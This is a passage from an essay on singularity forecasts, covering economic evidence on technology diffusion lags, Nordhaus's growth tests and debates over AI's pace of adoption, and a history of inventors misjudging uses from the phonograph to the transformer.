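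David told this story to reassure people who had given up on computers, so it is a better argument against the predicted dates than against the view that a technology will transform society. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. If the lag were as long as the motor's, the main effects of a machine built in 2029 would arrive in about 2069. But one example cannot establish how long the lag will be for AI, and David (1989) warned in a longer version of his paper that the analogy between computers and electricity has many limitations if taken literally.

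### Did earlier generations see more change?

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) rejects many singularity forecasters' assumption that technology already changes people's lives faster than it used to. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University, compares his life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, and she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent.

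Nordmann was born in 1956. He considers only information technology and new reproductive technologies, such as the contraceptive pill, to be comparably deep changes in his lifetime, and he sees no acceleration in reproductive technology. He watched men walk on the moon, but little came of it.

Nordmann thinks people believe technology is accelerating because they have seen a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity, which is almost flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He attributes the rise to capitalism, which creates new markets and divides labour ever more finely. In his view, the chart shows economic growth, and forecasters mistake that growth for technical acceleration.

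The two are different, but Nordmann separates them too sharply. Output per worker probably could not have kept rising for more than two centuries without engines, fertilisers and electricity. His argument also doesn't address Kurzweil's main evidence, the falling price of computing.

Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother depends on which inventions he lists, just as Kurzweil's chart depends on which milestones he includes. One reader of the article expected to agree with Nordmann but changed his mind after listing dozens of changes since about 1957. The age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States fell by well over half between 1970 and 2008, which counts against Nordmann's claim that illness and death from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated" in developed countries.

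Productivity statistics can be used to compare periods without choosing which inventions to count. Economists use growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, as a rough measure of technical progress. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon calculated that total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 and about a third as fast afterwards. It grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004, and 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014.

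The faster growth after 1994 fits David's prediction that computers would eventually raise productivity, but it lasted only a decade. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. So up to 2014, Nordmann was right that rapid progress in computing had not made the whole economy progress faster.

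He also suggests a reason. A "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from one drop of blood than older methods, and some enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform medical diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more physiological data than they could use. To diagnose a disease from the extra measurements, they would need great advances in physiology, pathology and systems biology. If those fields advance slowly, the new blood tests will not help patients much.

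### When does cheap computing take over an economy?

The Australian economist John Quiggin noticed a similar imbalance while he waited for Kurzweil's 2005 book. The American publisher had posted it to him, and it took six weeks to arrive, as it would have done in his great-grandfather's time, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes. (A reader of his *Singularity draft review* (2005) objected that the obstacle was legal, since a contract with a local publisher or permission to download the book would have got it to him much sooner.)

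Quiggin nevertheless took Moore's law seriously. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he asked what would happen if computing became a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. Computers might keep doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, and eventually add nothing more to economic growth. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, each of which would then improve as fast as computing. He thought this had happened in communications, where technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990. If the same happened in most of the economy, growth would be extraordinary even without superhuman machines.

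Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price halves every two years, after twenty years it is 1/1,024 of what it was. With an elasticity of ε, people then buy 1,024^ε times as much computing and spend 1,024^(ε − 1) times as much on it. The next table assumes that computing initially takes $5 of every $100 spent and that other spending stays at $95.

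| Elasticity | Increase in computing bought | Spending on computing after 20 years | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | $0.16 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 512-fold | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1,024-fold | $5 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 2,048-fold | $10 | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 32,768-fold | $160 | 63% |

Computing can take over the economy only if demand for it rises more than in proportion to the fall in its price. If the price falls about a thousandfold and the elasticity of demand is 0.9, people buy 512 times as much computing, but its share of their spending still falls by about half. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if the elasticity is very close to one.

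He also suggested why the elasticity might be close to one. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. Suppose the benefit from a quantity q of computing is b · ln(q), where b is a constant. People buy more until the benefit of one further unit, b/q, equals its price p. Total spending, pq, is then always b, so the elasticity is exactly one. Neil Thompson and his colleagues later found roughly this logarithmic relation in the fields they studied.

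In 2005, Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above one. Information technology accounted for a growing share of investment, but the part of the economy it drove was still small. When Quiggin (2026) reposted his review of Kurzweil's book in November 2026, he wrote that IT's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant for decades. He applied the same test to AI. Companies sell the use of AI models by the token, a short piece of text, and demand was growing fast as tokens became cheaper, but he didn't know whether it would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres.

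He thought AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became a reality. Otherwise, it might radically change a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, and investors would then lose most of the money they had put into data centres. Quiggin found the limited outcome a bit more plausible, citing a chart by the investor Paul Kedrosky that showed spending on tokens had flattened, but said nobody could tell for sure.

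A few years of sales cannot settle the question, because elasticity describes how people respond when the same product becomes cheaper, and AI models have also become more capable. Spending could rise because of the lower price or the better product. A pause in spending might also end when a new model can do something buyers have been waiting for.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

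William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, turned this kind of reasoning into a set of tests. He argues that rapid progress in computers need not speed up the economy, because it "does not run on bits alone". People can't eat the output of an iPhone, and producers need labour, energy and materials as well as information.

Nordhaus first considers consumers. If their demand for information is elastic, information comes to dominate their spending, and consumption eventually grows as fast as productivity in the information industries. Growth would then be fast, but it would not increase without limit. American data from 1929 to 2012 do not show even this effect. The goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percent a year. Information technology did gain share as its prices fell,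 but Nordhaus found no consistent sign that demand for it was elastic.

A true singularity can come only from production. In a simplified form of his model, output depends on labour and on information capital, meaning computers, software and the like. Write α for capital's share of income, h for the yearly growth in the productivity of capital, g_K for the growth of the capital stock and n for the growth of labour. Output then grows at the rate

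g = α(h + g_K) + (1 − α)n.

If labour is constant and capital grows at the same rate as output, this becomes g = αh/(1 − α). With h at 10 percent a year, output grows by 5 percent a year when capital's share is one third, 10 percent when it is one half, and 20 percent when it is two thirds. As the share approaches 100 percent, the growth rate rises without limit.

Capital's share rises only if firms can easily replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative cost changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises and growth accelerates, but if it is below one, labour becomes a bottleneck and growth falls towards the growth rate of the labour force. With an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10 percent, growth in Nordhaus's simulation exceeds the range of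 his chart after about 70 years.

He defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. His simulation reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes about 80 percent. He then checks American data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015, for six signs of such an acceleration.

| Test | What an approaching singularity requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
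| Productivity | Faster and faster growth | Fails: growth has slowed since 1970 |
| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | Passes, but reaches 80% only in about 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | An accelerating rise | Fails: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | Passes, but needs more than a century |
| Hidden productivity gains | Fast growth in the industries that use information technology | Fails: no broad acceleration |

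Nordhaus included the last test because Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics missed an explosion of productivity from Silicon Valley. If statisticians had undervalued the computers and software that other industries buy, those industries would appear to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no such effect across the economy.

The two passed tests are weak evidence. Capital's share of income may have risen partly because of housing or measurement errors, and computers' share of the capital stock had recently fallen, although the shares of software and research had risen. On the other hand, the date of 2100 would be too late under Nordhaus's own model. He reached it with a projection he calls primitive, in which capital's share rises in a straight line by about half a percentage point a year. In the model, the share rises faster as growth accelerates.

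These tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the mid-2010s, but they are less useful as an early warning. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes, so the model leaves out Good's feedback loop. If that loop started, growth could accelerate without the decades of warning that Nordhaus expects.

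An example in his own paper points to the same weakness. He writes that cutting an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit. Years of data on planes with one pilot would be of little use in predicting the effect of removing the last one. For the same reason, statistics from an economy in which people still do part of nearly every job may be a poor guide to one in which they do not.

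### Could AI shorten the lag?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of applications and the adoption of those applications, which they argue happen on different timescales. A laboratory may train a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it needs a suitable product, and then has to retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They therefore expect, as the median outcome rather than a certainty, that the major economic and social effects will take decades.

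The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view, which he calls the superintelligence perspective. Its supporters expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, and systems far more capable than any person soon afterwards. They think superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

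Unlike an electric motor, which could not design the factory that would make the best use of it, a sufficiently capable AI system could plan how to reorganise a company, write the software to connect its old systems, and train its employees. It could also run on computers and networks the company already has. If AI does this work well, progress in AI would both make the capability arrive sooner and shorten the lag before society changes. The history of the motor would then be a poor guide to the length of that lag.

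But AI would shorten only some parts of the lag. Suppose that design and planning take up half of a forty-year lag, and that AI does them ten times as fast. The lag would still be 22 years, because the other half goes to things like constructing buildings, running clinical trials and changing laws. To shorten the lag further, AI would have to speed these up too, or firms would have to avoid them. New companies sometimes can, as the industries that built electric factories from scratch did.

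The best evidence for a short lag comes from fields that need little rebuilding to use AI. Williams cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. METR thought AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration. But AI is unusually easy to introduce at an AI company, because the staff understand the technology, can use new models before anyone else, and mostly produce software. Williams also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had just found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others had verified it. Mathematicians can use such a proof at once, whereas a company with a new drug has to wait for trials.

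Williams leans towards the sceptics, because he thinks that predicting a transformation larger and faster than any in history requires extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against it, and he says the strongest objections suggest only that change will be slower, smaller or more uneven, not that it will go in another direction. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Williams predicts a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that AI may transform society, so their disagreement with him is smaller than the titles suggest and is mainly about how long the transformation will take.

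### Measuring how fast AI spreads

Consumers took up AI quickly. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, buying a computer cost far more than trying a chatbot, and many people in the survey used AI so rarely that it accounted for at most a few percent of working hours.

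Firms could take up AI faster than factories took up electric motors, even though a firm cannot change its work as easily as a person can open a chatbot. When a technology spreads along an S-curve that ends at 100 percent, the ratio of users to non-users grows exponentially. The corresponding ratio for electric power in factories doubled about every five years between 1899 and 1919. In a hypothetical case where the share of firms using AI rose from 20 to 25 percent in a year, the ratio would be doubling about every two and a half years. If that rate continued, half of all firms would be using AI less than four years later.

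Such a comparison would overstate the adoption of AI relative to that of electricity. David's figures weight motors by how much power they could supply, whereas a count of firms treats one that has rebuilt its business around AI the same as one that uses it for a few small tasks. By that standard, a factory owner with one electric fan would have counted as a user of electricity.

Profits would give a better idea of how deeply firms had changed. If more and more firms used AI but no more of them reported higher profits, many would probably have adopted it without reorganizing their work, like factories that installed electric motors but kept their old drive shafts. But profits could understate the benefit if competition forced firms to pass savings on to their customers.

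Flat profits would count against the idea that existing AI systems are already shortening the lag across the economy. They would not refute the superintelligence perspective, because its supporters expect the great changes only after AI can do most AI research without people.

Software should be among the first industries to show a shorter lag, because AI writes code well and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. Economists could check for this by comparing how much code programmers write with how many programs they release and how often people download them. If programmers wrote three times as much code but released only slightly more programs, the delay would come from the remaining human work of deciding what to build, checking that it works and finding someone who wants it. Download counts would miss the programs that companies write for their own use, which could become a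 larger part of the benefit as writing software gets cheaper.

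## Why do inventors often misjudge what their inventions will be used for?

American factory owners took decades to rebuild around the electric motor, but they knew from the start that it was for driving machines. With many other inventions, people also had to find out what the invention was good for, and the inventor had often misjudged it. Critics cite this history against the last step of a singularity forecast, which describes how people will live with machines that nobody has built yet. Their usual examples are the phonograph, the telephone, radio and e-mail. All four became important for a use other than the one their inventors or first sellers intended, but the inventors foresaw more than popular versions of these stories suggest.

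### Edison's phonograph

Thomas Edison discovered the phonograph in 1877 while building a machine to repeat telegraph messages stored as dents in paper. When he turned the paper very fast, it made a hum that sounded like indistinct talking. He added a diaphragm that vibrated when he spoke and pressed the vibrations into the paper, and the machine played his voice back.

A year later, Edison predicted the phonograph's uses in *The Phonograph and its Future*, an article for the *North American Review*. He called letter-writing and other dictation its "main utility". A businessman would speak a letter onto a sheet of tinfoil and post it, and his correspondent would play it, so neither would need a clerk. Edison also expected recorded books, spelling lessons, talking dolls, clocks that called people to lunch, and recordings of the last words of dying relatives. He wrote that the phonograph would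 "undoubtedly be liberally devoted to music". In one of his examples, a friend sings a song on a morning visit so that the family can play it to guests that evening.

Edison's numbered list of ten uses for the phonograph comes from *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), which summarised his 1878 article, although many accounts date the list itself to 1878. Dictation is first and music fourth. Edison declared that his predictions had come true because the improved machine could do all ten things. But the public was only just about to get the machine, so this showed only that the uses were technically possible.

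His ranking affected how he judged the early design. In 1878 he admitted that playback lost some of the quality of a voice, but called this "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". He was right about dictation, because a clerk only needs to make out the words, but the loss was a serious fault for music. He conceded that quality was the one thing still missing from a recording of the soprano Adelina Patti. He also thought 50 to 100 playings per record were enough for all practical purposes, which is true of a letter but not of a popular song.

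According to the Early Office Museum's *Antique Dictating Machines*, the office phonographs that Edison began selling in 1878 worked badly, sold in small numbers and had no significant effect on office work. The wax cylinders he introduced ten years later lasted for thousands of playings, and he could copy them cheaply. From 1889, saloon owners installed coin-operated phonographs that played music. By October 1892, *The Phonogram*, the trade paper of the American phonograph companies, was advertising records of bands, cornets, banjos and singers in the same issue as an article on dictation.

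### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1996) gives this as an example of people mistaking a new technology for a better version of an old one. He reports that Western Union, the telegraph company, declined to buy the patent for $100,000, but that in 1879 it agreed to leave the telephone business if Bell stayed out of telegraphy. Western Union must therefore have changed its mind and entered the business within three years of the patent.

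The telephone companies took much longer to accept social calls. In *Gardez le contact!*, the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) studied the history of American telephone advertising and concluded that the industry expected people to use the telephone as they had used the telegraph, its direct ancestor. According to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a University of Houston series on technology, advertisers recommended the telephone for urgent messages and ordering groceries, while companies complained about frivolous calls and told customers to be businesslike. Fischer's book *America Calling* examines three Californian communities through advertisements, oral histories, company letters and statistics. Fischer found, according to the bookseller Powell's, that women were especially keen users and that the industry at first discouraged them.

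*Smithsonian Magazine* describes a 1909 survey in which a telephone manager classed 30 percent of calls as "idle gossip". The manager disapproved of these calls, which lasted 7.5 minutes on average. If the other calls averaged two minutes, gossip took up about 62 percent of the total time on the line. Telephone companies began to sell the telephone as a way to stay close to friends and family only in the 1920s, after realising that they could make more money from social calls than from business calls.

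Fischer credits the change to consumers alone. They discovered the use, but the companies helped spread it once they started advertising it. The companies' long resistance also does not prove that managers failed to foresee social calls. At least one manager had measured them by 1909. Where customers paid a fixed monthly fee and shared a line with their neighbours, a long chat earned the company nothing extra and kept other people from calling, so a manager could understand what his customers wanted and still have a reason to discourage it.

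Edison had noticed the social use three decades earlier. In the 1878 article he complained that the telephone left no record of what people said, which restricted it to "simple conversational chit-chat" and minor business. He proposed to fix this by attaching a phonograph.

### Radio

Guglielmo Marconi, who developed radio in the 1890s, expected it to carry messages between two points that no wire could connect, such as a ship and the shore. According to Rosenberg, Marconi thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies, all of which wanted to send private messages over long distances. In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company said that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string a wire.

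A radio signal spreads in all directions, so anyone with a receiver can listen. This was a defect for a company selling private messages, but broadcasting depends on it. According to Rosenberg, a future leader of the industry responded to an early proposal for public broadcasting by saying he could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass audience.

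Amateurs helped find radio's other uses. In 1920 Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, attracted listeners around Pittsburgh by playing records over his home transmitter. A local department store began selling receivers to people who wanted to hear him, and Westinghouse opened a regular station that November. David Sarnoff, who later led the Radio Corporation of America, had imagined a receiver in every household for news and music. Rosenberg credits Sarnoff with the imagination that Marconi lacked, although Marconi understood the technology far better.

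Broadcasters also needed a way to pay for programmes that anyone could hear for free. American stations sold advertising, while Britain charged households a licence fee. Marconi could not have worked out either arrangement from the physics of radio waves.

### E-mail on the ARPANET

The American defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built the ARPANET mainly so that researchers could use one another's computers, which were scarce and expensive. Lawrence Roberts, who planned the network, wrote in 1967 that it could also carry messages between people but that this was not an important reason to build it. The historian Janet Abbate recounts this in *Inventing the Internet* (1999).

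The network began operating in 1969. People who shared a single large computer could already leave each other messages on it. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, a programmer at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, combined a program for leaving such messages with one that copied files between computers, though nobody had assigned him the task. Two years later, an ARPA study found that e-mail made up about three quarters of the network's traffic. Roberts quickly changed his mind and wrote a program for sorting and managing his own mail.

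Some people at ARPA had expected this. In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both run the agency's computing office, published an essay on the computer as a communication device. Taylor had also started the ARPANET project. Even so, the agency funded the network for another reason.

An essay quoted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) finds that in such cases people use new technologies, such as the telephone and the car, to do what they have always wanted to do, such as stay in touch. If this pattern were reliable, forecasters could predict uses from lasting human desires instead of inventors' plans. It fits e-mail well, but it would have misled them about the phonograph. Edison wanted people to use it to send their voices to friends and colleagues, but they preferred to listen to banjo music played by strangers.

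### Why foresight fails

Rosenberg does not think these mistakes show that earlier generations were foolish, and he doubts that people will get much better at avoiding them. One reason is that new technologies are usually primitive at first. Around 1949, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saw no large market for computers. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes, so Watson may have been right about machines like that. He failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become.

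Experts have made the same error about other machines. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Someone who extended a trend in the price and speed of computing, as Kurzweil does, could have avoided Watson's mistake but would not have known what people would do with billions of cheap computers.

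Many uses also depend on other inventions. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research centre, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never been important in communications. The laser was useless for carrying telephone calls until optical fibres could transmit its light over long distances, which the fibres of the early 1960s could not do. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. To foresee this, the lawyers would have had to predict that optical fibres would improve and be combined with lasers.

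The number of possible combinations of inventions rises faster than the number of inventions. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Faster technical progress could make an invention's uses harder to foresee, because each new device can combine with more things that did not exist when its inventor designed it.

People also tend to judge a new device by the one it resembles. In the 1830s many people saw railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the land was too hilly for a canal. American companies first thought of the video recorder as equipment for television stations. RCA and Ampex, the American pioneers, gave up before they had a usable product for the home, while Sony and Matsushita made thousands of small improvements and sold recorders to households. The laser, by contrast, didn't replace anything, so people had no older device from which to guess its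 uses.

Inventors often have one narrow problem in mind. British engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, built machines to solve differential equations. In 1956 he said it would be an amazing coincidence if the same design also suited a department store's billing. By then J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, had been running business calculations on its own computer for about five years.

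Inventors also cannot work out what people want from technical knowledge alone. When Sony's Akio Morita saw a market for the Walkman, batteries, magnetic tape and earphones already existed, but nobody had thought of selling recorded music to people out walking. Inventors can correctly predict how people will use a machine and still misjudge how many will pay for it. Concorde flew passengers faster than sound, as its designers intended, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

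The historian Joel Mokyr, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, added laws, markets and organised resistance to the list. In nineteenth-century France, for example, opponents of Barthélemy Thimonnier's sewing machine burned down his workshop. Technology depends on institutions that are also changing unpredictably.

Rosenberg concludes that "ignorance" often describes the inventor's position better than "uncertainty". Someone who bets on a die doesn't know which face will come up but knows the six possibilities and their chances. The early developers of the laser could not list its possible uses in this way, so they could not have assigned useful probabilities to them.

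### Who decides what a device is for?

The philosopher Don Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, argues that designers cannot fix what an object will be used for. He calls the belief that they can the "designer fallacy". The name echoes the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the mistake of treating an author's intentions as the final authority on what a poem means. In Ihde's account, uses arise from the interaction of designers, materials and users. Edison's plans, the sound quality of tinfoil and wax, and the tastes of people in saloons all helped determine what the phonograph became.

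In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker describe how users shape inventions. Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men found the high-wheeled model an exciting way to show off, partly because it was dangerous, while many women and older men considered it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker say that these groups saw two different machines in the same object, and that manufacturers responded to both by making faster models as well as safer ones.

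The air-filled tyre helped to settle the contest. Its makers offered it as a way to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres until bicycles fitted with them began to win races. Because the tyre added speed as well as comfort, one low-wheeled design could then satisfy both groups.

This account explains why studying an object is not enough to predict its use. A forecaster would also need to know which groups will adopt it, what each will want, and whose demands manufacturers will follow. But Pinch and Bijker worked out these answers after the event, and their theory does not predict which group will prevail. Users also cannot impose any purpose they like. If the new tyres had been slower, racers would not have adopted them, whatever anyone thought they were for. Mokyr makes a similar point using biology. Scientists can predict that a 300-pound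 insect would not survive, but they cannot predict which new species will appear.

Users may be better placed than inventors to find new uses for a product because they start with a problem. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of people who adapt IKEA products, discusses "functional fixedness", the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual function. Someone who starts with a problem and looks for anything that might solve it should be less prone to this than someone who starts with the product and asks what else it could do. An inventor with a finished device usually starts with the product, while its users have many problems that the inventor has never encountered.

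### New uses for approved drugs

Regulators record an intended use for every drug, so medicines offer a better test of how often users find unplanned purposes than stories about famous inventions, which cannot show frequency. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular conditions, and doctors may then prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. Beta blockers, for example, began as a treatment for two heart conditions, and Rosenberg reports that doctors later used them for more than 20 conditions, including stomach bleeding and alcoholism.

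In 2006 Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel published a study of who discovers new uses for drugs. They took 29 new drugs that the FDA had approved in 1998 and searched the medical literature of the next five years for new applications. They found 143, about five per drug. They traced the first report of each, using patents as well as articles, and asked its authors whether they had originated the idea. Practising clinicians had made 82 of the discoveries, or 57 percent, without the involvement of researchers at drug companies or universities.

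This is much better evidence than a collection of anecdotes, because DeMonaco and his colleagues chose the drugs by their year of approval, before knowing whether their later uses would be surprising. But they measured who discovered a use, not whether the maker could have foreseen it. A company might suspect that its drug would help with a second condition but decide that the trials would cost too much. The five-year search also counted reported applications, which may not have worked or reached many patients.

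Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio came closer to measuring how surprising new uses are in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (2017). Biologists use "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. The three researchers use it for a hidden function that emerges in an existing technology. They classed about 42 percent of the new functions of existing drugs as exaptations, so most did not depend on a hidden property of the drug. But most of the radical innovations in their sample did, and nearly all the radical ones were in markets very distant from the drug's original market. The new uses that changed medicine most were therefore among the hardest to foresee from the drug's original use.

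Doctors still prescribe drugs mostly for their approved uses. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (2025) reports that in a 2001 survey of American office-based doctors, 21 percent of prescriptions for the drugs covered were off-label. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* adds that 73 percent of those off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support. Only about 6 percent of all the prescriptions, then, were both off-label and well supported.

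Users can misjudge a technology too, so its most common use may not be a good one. The FDA approved tiagabine as an additional treatment for partial epilepsy. Off-label use rose from 20 percent of the total in 1998 to 94 percent in 2004, although the drug could cause seizures when doctors prescribed it as the sole or main treatment.

Valuable new uses may spread slowly. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong (2016), in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations*, found that clinicians who discover new uses typically put little effort into telling others, even though doing so helps valuable discoveries spread. The FDA also restricts companies' promotion of off-label uses. So a forecaster who knew about a valuable new use might still overestimate how quickly it would become common.

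### Do the famous cases prove too much?

The economist Luc Soete, another commentator on Rosenberg's paper, suspected that historians write about certain technologies because their effects were so unexpected. Rosenberg had called his evidence anecdotal but said he had deliberately included many of the century's most important innovations. Soete wanted a fuller list of major technologies, chosen by a stated rule.

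Surprising uses could seem much more common than they are if historians favor inventions that had them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inventions end up with a surprising main use, and that historians write about 40 of those 50 but only 20 of the other 950. Two thirds of the inventions in their books would then have surprising main uses, compared with 5 percent of all inventions.

Many important inventions have done what their makers intended. Electric lamps light rooms, aeroplanes carry passengers, and vaccines prevent the diseases their developers targeted. Rosenberg himself cites surveys showing that companies spent about 80 percent of their research budgets on improving existing products, whose uses they already knew. The drug figures suggest that both sides are partly right, since many new uses appear but most prescriptions follow the label. Drugs may not represent other technologies, though,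 because a chemical can affect many organs at once and so may have more hidden functions than most machines. But a computer can run any program written for it, which gives it more possible uses than any drug.

Soete also doubted that all technologies are equally uncertain. He contrasted drug research, which involves much trial and error, with chip design, which follows a fairly straightforward path of miniaturisation. He thought experts could say more about the consequences of chips, and cited Robert Howe of IBM on intelligent assistants and electronic banking, both of which are ordinary thirty years later. But knowing how small chips will become is not enough to predict how people will use them. Engineers in 1996 could have forecast the chips of 2006 quite accurately without knowing that people would soon spend hours a day on social networks.

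Some people correctly predicted how famous inventions would be used, so the claim that nobody can foresee a technology's uses is too strong. Edison predicted recorded music, Sarnoff predicted broadcasting, and Licklider and Taylor expected people to communicate through computers. But it was hard to tell at the time which predictions were right, because people who were just as well informed made wrong ones. In 1939, the *New York Times* predicted that television would never seriously compete with radio because American families had no time to sit with their eyes on a screen.

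Edison's list shows what remains of the argument. Nearly everything on it eventually happened, but at very different times and on very different scales.

| Use on Edison's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dictation | Early machines sold badly, and later ones found a limited market in offices |
| Music | A growing business by 1892 and later the phonograph's main use |
| Talking toys | Edison's talking doll went on sale in 1890 and failed within weeks |
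| Preserving languages | The anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy speakers in Maine in 1890 |
| Books for blind people | A national service for blind Americans began in the 1930s |
| Recording telephone messages | Answering machines became common in American homes in the 1980s |

In his 1878 article, Edison predicted most of what people would do with recorded sound over the next hundred years. But a reader could not have known from the article which use would create an industry within twenty years, which would fail in the shops, and which would have to wait a century. Edison ranked office use highest, so an investor who followed his ranking would have put money into office equipment.

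## Have the uses of AI followed its makers' plans?

AI is a better-documented test than the phonograph of whether makers foresee how people will use their inventions. AI companies can count what people ask their systems to do, whereas historians can only estimate how much people used the phonograph for music and how much for dictation. Current singularity forecasts also rest on these AI systems, which depend on two inventions that their makers first designed for narrower jobs.

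### Graphics chips and the transformer

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that calculates the colours of the pixels in moving images. Each pixel needs similar arithmetic, so engineers gave GPUs many small processors that work at the same time. In the 1990s Nvidia and its competitors sold GPUs mainly to people who played video games. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple multiplications and additions on big tables of numbers, which GPUs can do quickly too.

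At first, researchers who wanted this speed had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Two years later, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a graphics chip could train a large neural network up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for gamers.

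Nvidia did not design its early chips for neural networks, but by 2007 it was looking for customers outside games, especially scientists and engineers. It expected somebody to need a lot of parallel arithmetic but did not know who would need the most. The unexpected use of its chips for AI also helped Kurzweil's side of the argument, because he had predicted cheaper computing whatever the chips were for, and gamers paid for much of the development that AI researchers later relied on.

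The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better way to translate. The leading translation programs of the time mostly read a sentence one word after another, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words of a sentence with one another at once, so a GPU can do the calculations in parallel. The transformer set a record for a single model on a standard English-to-French test after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

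Vaswani and his colleagues tested the design on only one other task, working out the grammar of English sentences, but they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. Researchers have since applied it to all three. A large transformer trained only to predict the next word in a huge collection of texts also learns to translate, summarise and write computer programs. This ability made the transformer famous, but their paper did not mention it.

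### The chatbot that OpenAI nearly shelved

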